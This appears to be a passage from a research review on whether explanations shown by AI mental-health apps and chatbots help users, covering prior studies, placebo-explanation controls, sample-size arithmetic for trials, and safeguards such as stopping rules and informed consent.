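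Readers also care where advice comes from. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* reports a preference for human-derived decision support in depression care. In the survey *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, people said they would be more willing to act when a clinician used an explainable, rule-based tool. But the situations were imagined, and a rule-based tool differs from other AI in more than its explanations. Researchers testing explanations should therefore tell every group the same thing about who or what is giving the advice.

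### What happened when users saw reasons?

In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. About two-thirds of them saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the chatbot's suggestion. The panel stated the chatbot's values, stressing either empathy or expertise. The same prompt produced the suggestions in all three groups (empathy, expertise and no panel), so the panel looked like a reason for the advice but apparently did not affect it.

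| | Empathy panel | Expertise panel | No panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy (0 to 100) | 55.6* | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 71.6* | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71* | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Wish to talk to it again (1 to 7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

*Average ratings from Cox and colleagues. An asterisk marks a significant difference from no panel.*

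"Understanding" in the second row means whether people felt that the chatbot understood their goals and needs, not whether they understood the chatbot. One participant misread the expertise panel as confirmation that the advice came from reliable sources, though the same prompt had produced the suggestions for people who saw no panel. Others felt let down when the chatbot displayed careful thought and then made a basic suggestion.

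The group without a panel also didn't get the five-second pause. Some participants took the pause as a sign of effort, so part of the effect may come from waiting rather than reading. Several said the panel made them more willing to follow the suggestion, but Cox and colleagues didn't record whether anyone followed it or felt better afterwards.

*Prediction for Retrospection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring relief. In the study, 36 students used a stress app called MindScope for 25 days. During the first ten days, the students rated their stress and the app learned to predict it from phone data. During the remaining 15, the app reported a predicted stress level four times a day. Each student spent five of those days without explanations, five with explanations that named broad categories such as sleep or phone use, and five with explanations that gave specific details,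 in varying order.

Students rated both kinds of explanation as more useful than no explanation, by 0.75 points for categories and 0.97 for details on a seven-point scale. Their trust in the app and their estimates of its accuracy didn't differ significantly. Scores on the Perceived Stress Scale, which runs from 0 to 40, fell by about 3 points in the first ten days, before anyone had seen a prediction or an explanation. The further fall of about 0.7 points over the other 15 days wasn't significant. The study had no control group, so even the early fall may not be due to the app.

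The interviews include a worrying example of how explanations can affect decisions. One student saw from an explanation that walking a lot was associated with reports of high stress, and considered travelling only by car to see whether that helped. The explanation described what the model used to predict stress, but the student took it as a clue to what causes stress. Walking less could easily be bad for someone who is depressed.

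Neither study measured symptoms of depression or anxiety. *Belief based agent explanations to encourage behaviour change* tested empathic and neutral versions of a virtual adviser on study stress, to separate the effect of explanations from that of friendliness. Its outcomes were rapport and intentions to change, so it doesn't show whether symptoms improved either. More relevant evidence may come from *Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages*, the protocol for a study of people with alcohol use disorder whose aims include clinical benefit.

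### Comparing a real reason with an empty one

If people do better with an explanation than without one, they may have used what it says, or getting any reason at all may have been enough. To tell these apart, researchers need a group that reads a placebo explanation, which sounds like a reason but gives no information about the choice. In the message example, the placebo could be "We chose this message using the information in your account."

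Suppose 40 per cent of people do the breathing exercise when given no reason, 52 per cent when given the empty reason and 55 per cent when given the real one. Only 3 of the 15 percentage points gained by giving the real reason come from its content.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes several studies that used this control. In a study of a system that recommends healthy choices, empty reasons changed people's trust as much as real ones did. In another, empty reasons strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier. Content can still matter when people have something to learn. In the same researchers' earlier work on chess puzzles, people did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after empty ones.

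*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a different placebo, an explanation written for another case. Participants judged the size of a model's error, and all of them also saw technical information about the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for another case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

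*Results from *Quality Without Usefulness*.*

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups, but each group gave at most 240 answers, so the study could have missed a real gain of several percentage points. Matching explanations raised confidence significantly. The effect of mismatched explanations was just short of significant (p = 0.051), and confidence didn't differ significantly between the two kinds.

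An explanation from another case is a poor control for people in distress, because someone who slept well could read that they slept badly. A true but uninformative sentence is safer. It should match the real explanation in length, tone and timing, or the comparison will have the same weakness as the five-second pause.

### A trial of the policy and the explanation together

A trial could randomly assign people to a personalised policy or to random messages, and separately to explanations or none. This gives four equal groups, and everyone counts in both comparisons. For a difference of d standard deviations, the total number of people needed for either comparison is

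N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 from an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With d = 0.2, N = 4 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 784, or 196 in each group. If changes in PHQ-8 scores have a standard deviation of 5, a d of 0.2 is a difference of one point.

A harder question is whether explanations help more under one policy than under the other. For example, they might improve symptoms by 0.3 standard deviations with the personalised policy and by 0.1 with random messages, a difference of 0.2. To estimate it, researchers subtract one difference from another, which adds up the uncertainty of four small groups. If σ² is the variance of the outcome, the variances of the two estimates are:

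- effect of explanations overall: σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N
- difference in that effect between policies: 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

The variance is four times as large, so the trial needs four times as many people (16 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 3,136). If the difference is only 0.1, the trial needs 12,544 people.

A developer may only want to know whether explanations help people who have the personalised policy. That takes 784 people with that policy, or 1,568 in total in a balanced trial. Adding a third group that gets empty reasons would raise the number needed for overall comparisons from 784 to 1,176, because each kind of explanation needs 392 people. All these figures count only people who finish the trial. If 15 per cent drop out, roughly as in StayWell, a trial that needs 784 people would have to recruit about 920, and one that needs 3,136 would have to recruit about 3,700.

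Existing studies have varied either the choice of message or the explanation, but not both together. For example, *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) varied the choice of message, giving 29 parents of young children both random and personalised stress exercises over four weeks.

| Study | People | What varied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| StayWell | 1,121 | Choice of message | Depression and anxiety |
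| Newby and colleagues' student trial | 1,282 | Programme | Depression, anxiety and stress |
| Cox and colleagues | 234 | Displayed thinking | Ratings of the chatbot |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 | Recommendation and explanation | Choice of drug |
| Kim and colleagues | 36 | Explanation | Ratings and perceived stress |
| Stress exercises for parents | 29 | Choice of exercise | Stress |

With the four-group design, a trial the size of StayWell could detect an overall effect of 0.2 but would have only about a 39 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between policies.

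In the groups that get random messages, the true reason for each message is "We picked this at random," so readers will learn which policy they have and may expect less from it. The trial can still test whether explanations help more when there is a personal reason to give, but comparing the effect of the same words under both policies would require giving some people false reasons.

Explanations may also change the agent's policy. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which some people trusted a program's assessment of their emotions over their own. If reading "yesterday was a low day" leads someone to rate today lower, a personalised agent will learn from that rating, and after a few weeks it may send different messages. Researchers who want to measure only the effect of reading the explanations would have to stop the agent from learning during the trial.

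### Randomising explanations from day to day

A smaller trial could show each person an explanation on randomly chosen mornings and not on others. Each person would then be compared with themselves, as in the antidepressant experiment, where 200 clinicians were enough to detect a difference of 0.2.

If explanations change the day's rating by 0.2 of the standard deviation of one person's ratings, the formula now gives 784 mornings instead of 784 people. About 13 people can provide that many mornings in 60 days, assuming that they answer every day, that the mornings are independent and that everyone responds equally to explanations. If the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, the number of people rises only to about 31.

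The saving applies only to outcomes that can change within a day, such as the next mood rating or whether the person does the exercise. Everyone gets a similar mix of mornings with and without explanations, so the final PHQ-8 scores can't measure the explanations' effect.

The other problem is carry-over, in which one morning's explanation affects later mornings. Suppose an explanation raises that day's mood rating by 0.3 points and the next day's by 0.15. The comparison measures only the 0.3, because mornings with and without an explanation are equally likely to follow a day that had one. An app that explained every message would raise ratings by 0.45.

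Learning makes this worse, because someone who has learned that the agent suggests breathing exercises on low days won't forget it when the explanation is hidden. If the first explanation provides all the benefit, outcomes will look the same on later mornings with and without explanations, and the trial will wrongly suggest that explanations don't help.

Showing each version for several days in a row creates order effects. Some MindScope students saw the detailed explanations first, when the app had the least data about them, and it often reported that it didn't have enough. Most complaints about wrong details came from this group. A break between versions might let an effect on mood fade, but it can't remove what people have learned. Researchers could use daily randomisation to study whether people do the exercise, and separate groups to study understanding and symptoms.

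### When should an app withhold or delay an explanation?

People in acute distress may treat a reason as an order, so an app should first offer someone in crisis help and give the explanation later, when they are calmer. Pendse and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people in a poor mood seek out more negative information online, which lowers their mood further. Daily reminders of low ratings could have a similar effect, so the app might put the reason behind a link.

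A delay shouldn't keep people from correcting a mistake that matters. If an app alerts a clinician because it misread a message, the person needs to know straight away what it misread, and the clinician should get the full record immediately.

If the app withholds explanations from some people in a trial, researchers should still analyze them in their assigned group. Leaving them out will remove the most distressed members of the group with explanations and make that group look healthier than it is.

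The trial also needs stopping rules. The app could turn off explanations for a participant who asks, or whose symptoms worsen by an amount fixed in advance, and a clinician could then check on that participant. The PHQ-8 leaves out the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts, so the trial needs another way to ask about them.

An independent committee should compare the groups during the trial, but it may not notice harm quickly. Suppose 5 per cent of people get much worse without explanations and 10 per cent with them. When 98 people in each group have finished, the expected numbers who got much worse are about 5 and 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When 392 in each group have finished, the expected numbers are about 20 and 39. That is much stronger evidence, but the trial is over by then. The rules for individual participants therefore have to provide most of the protection.

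People should also agree in advance to receive empty reasons. *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps* (2021) reports an experiment with a commercial app in which the supposedly personalised recommendations were random. A trial can avoid this kind of deception by telling people at the start, "Some of the reasons you see will be general and won't tell you how we chose the message." The warning may make people more sceptical of every reason, including the real ones, and so shrink the effect the researchers are looking for. It still seems worth giving when participants are already distressed. Afterwards, the researchers should tell participants which reasons were real, in case anyone has changed their habits because of an empty one.
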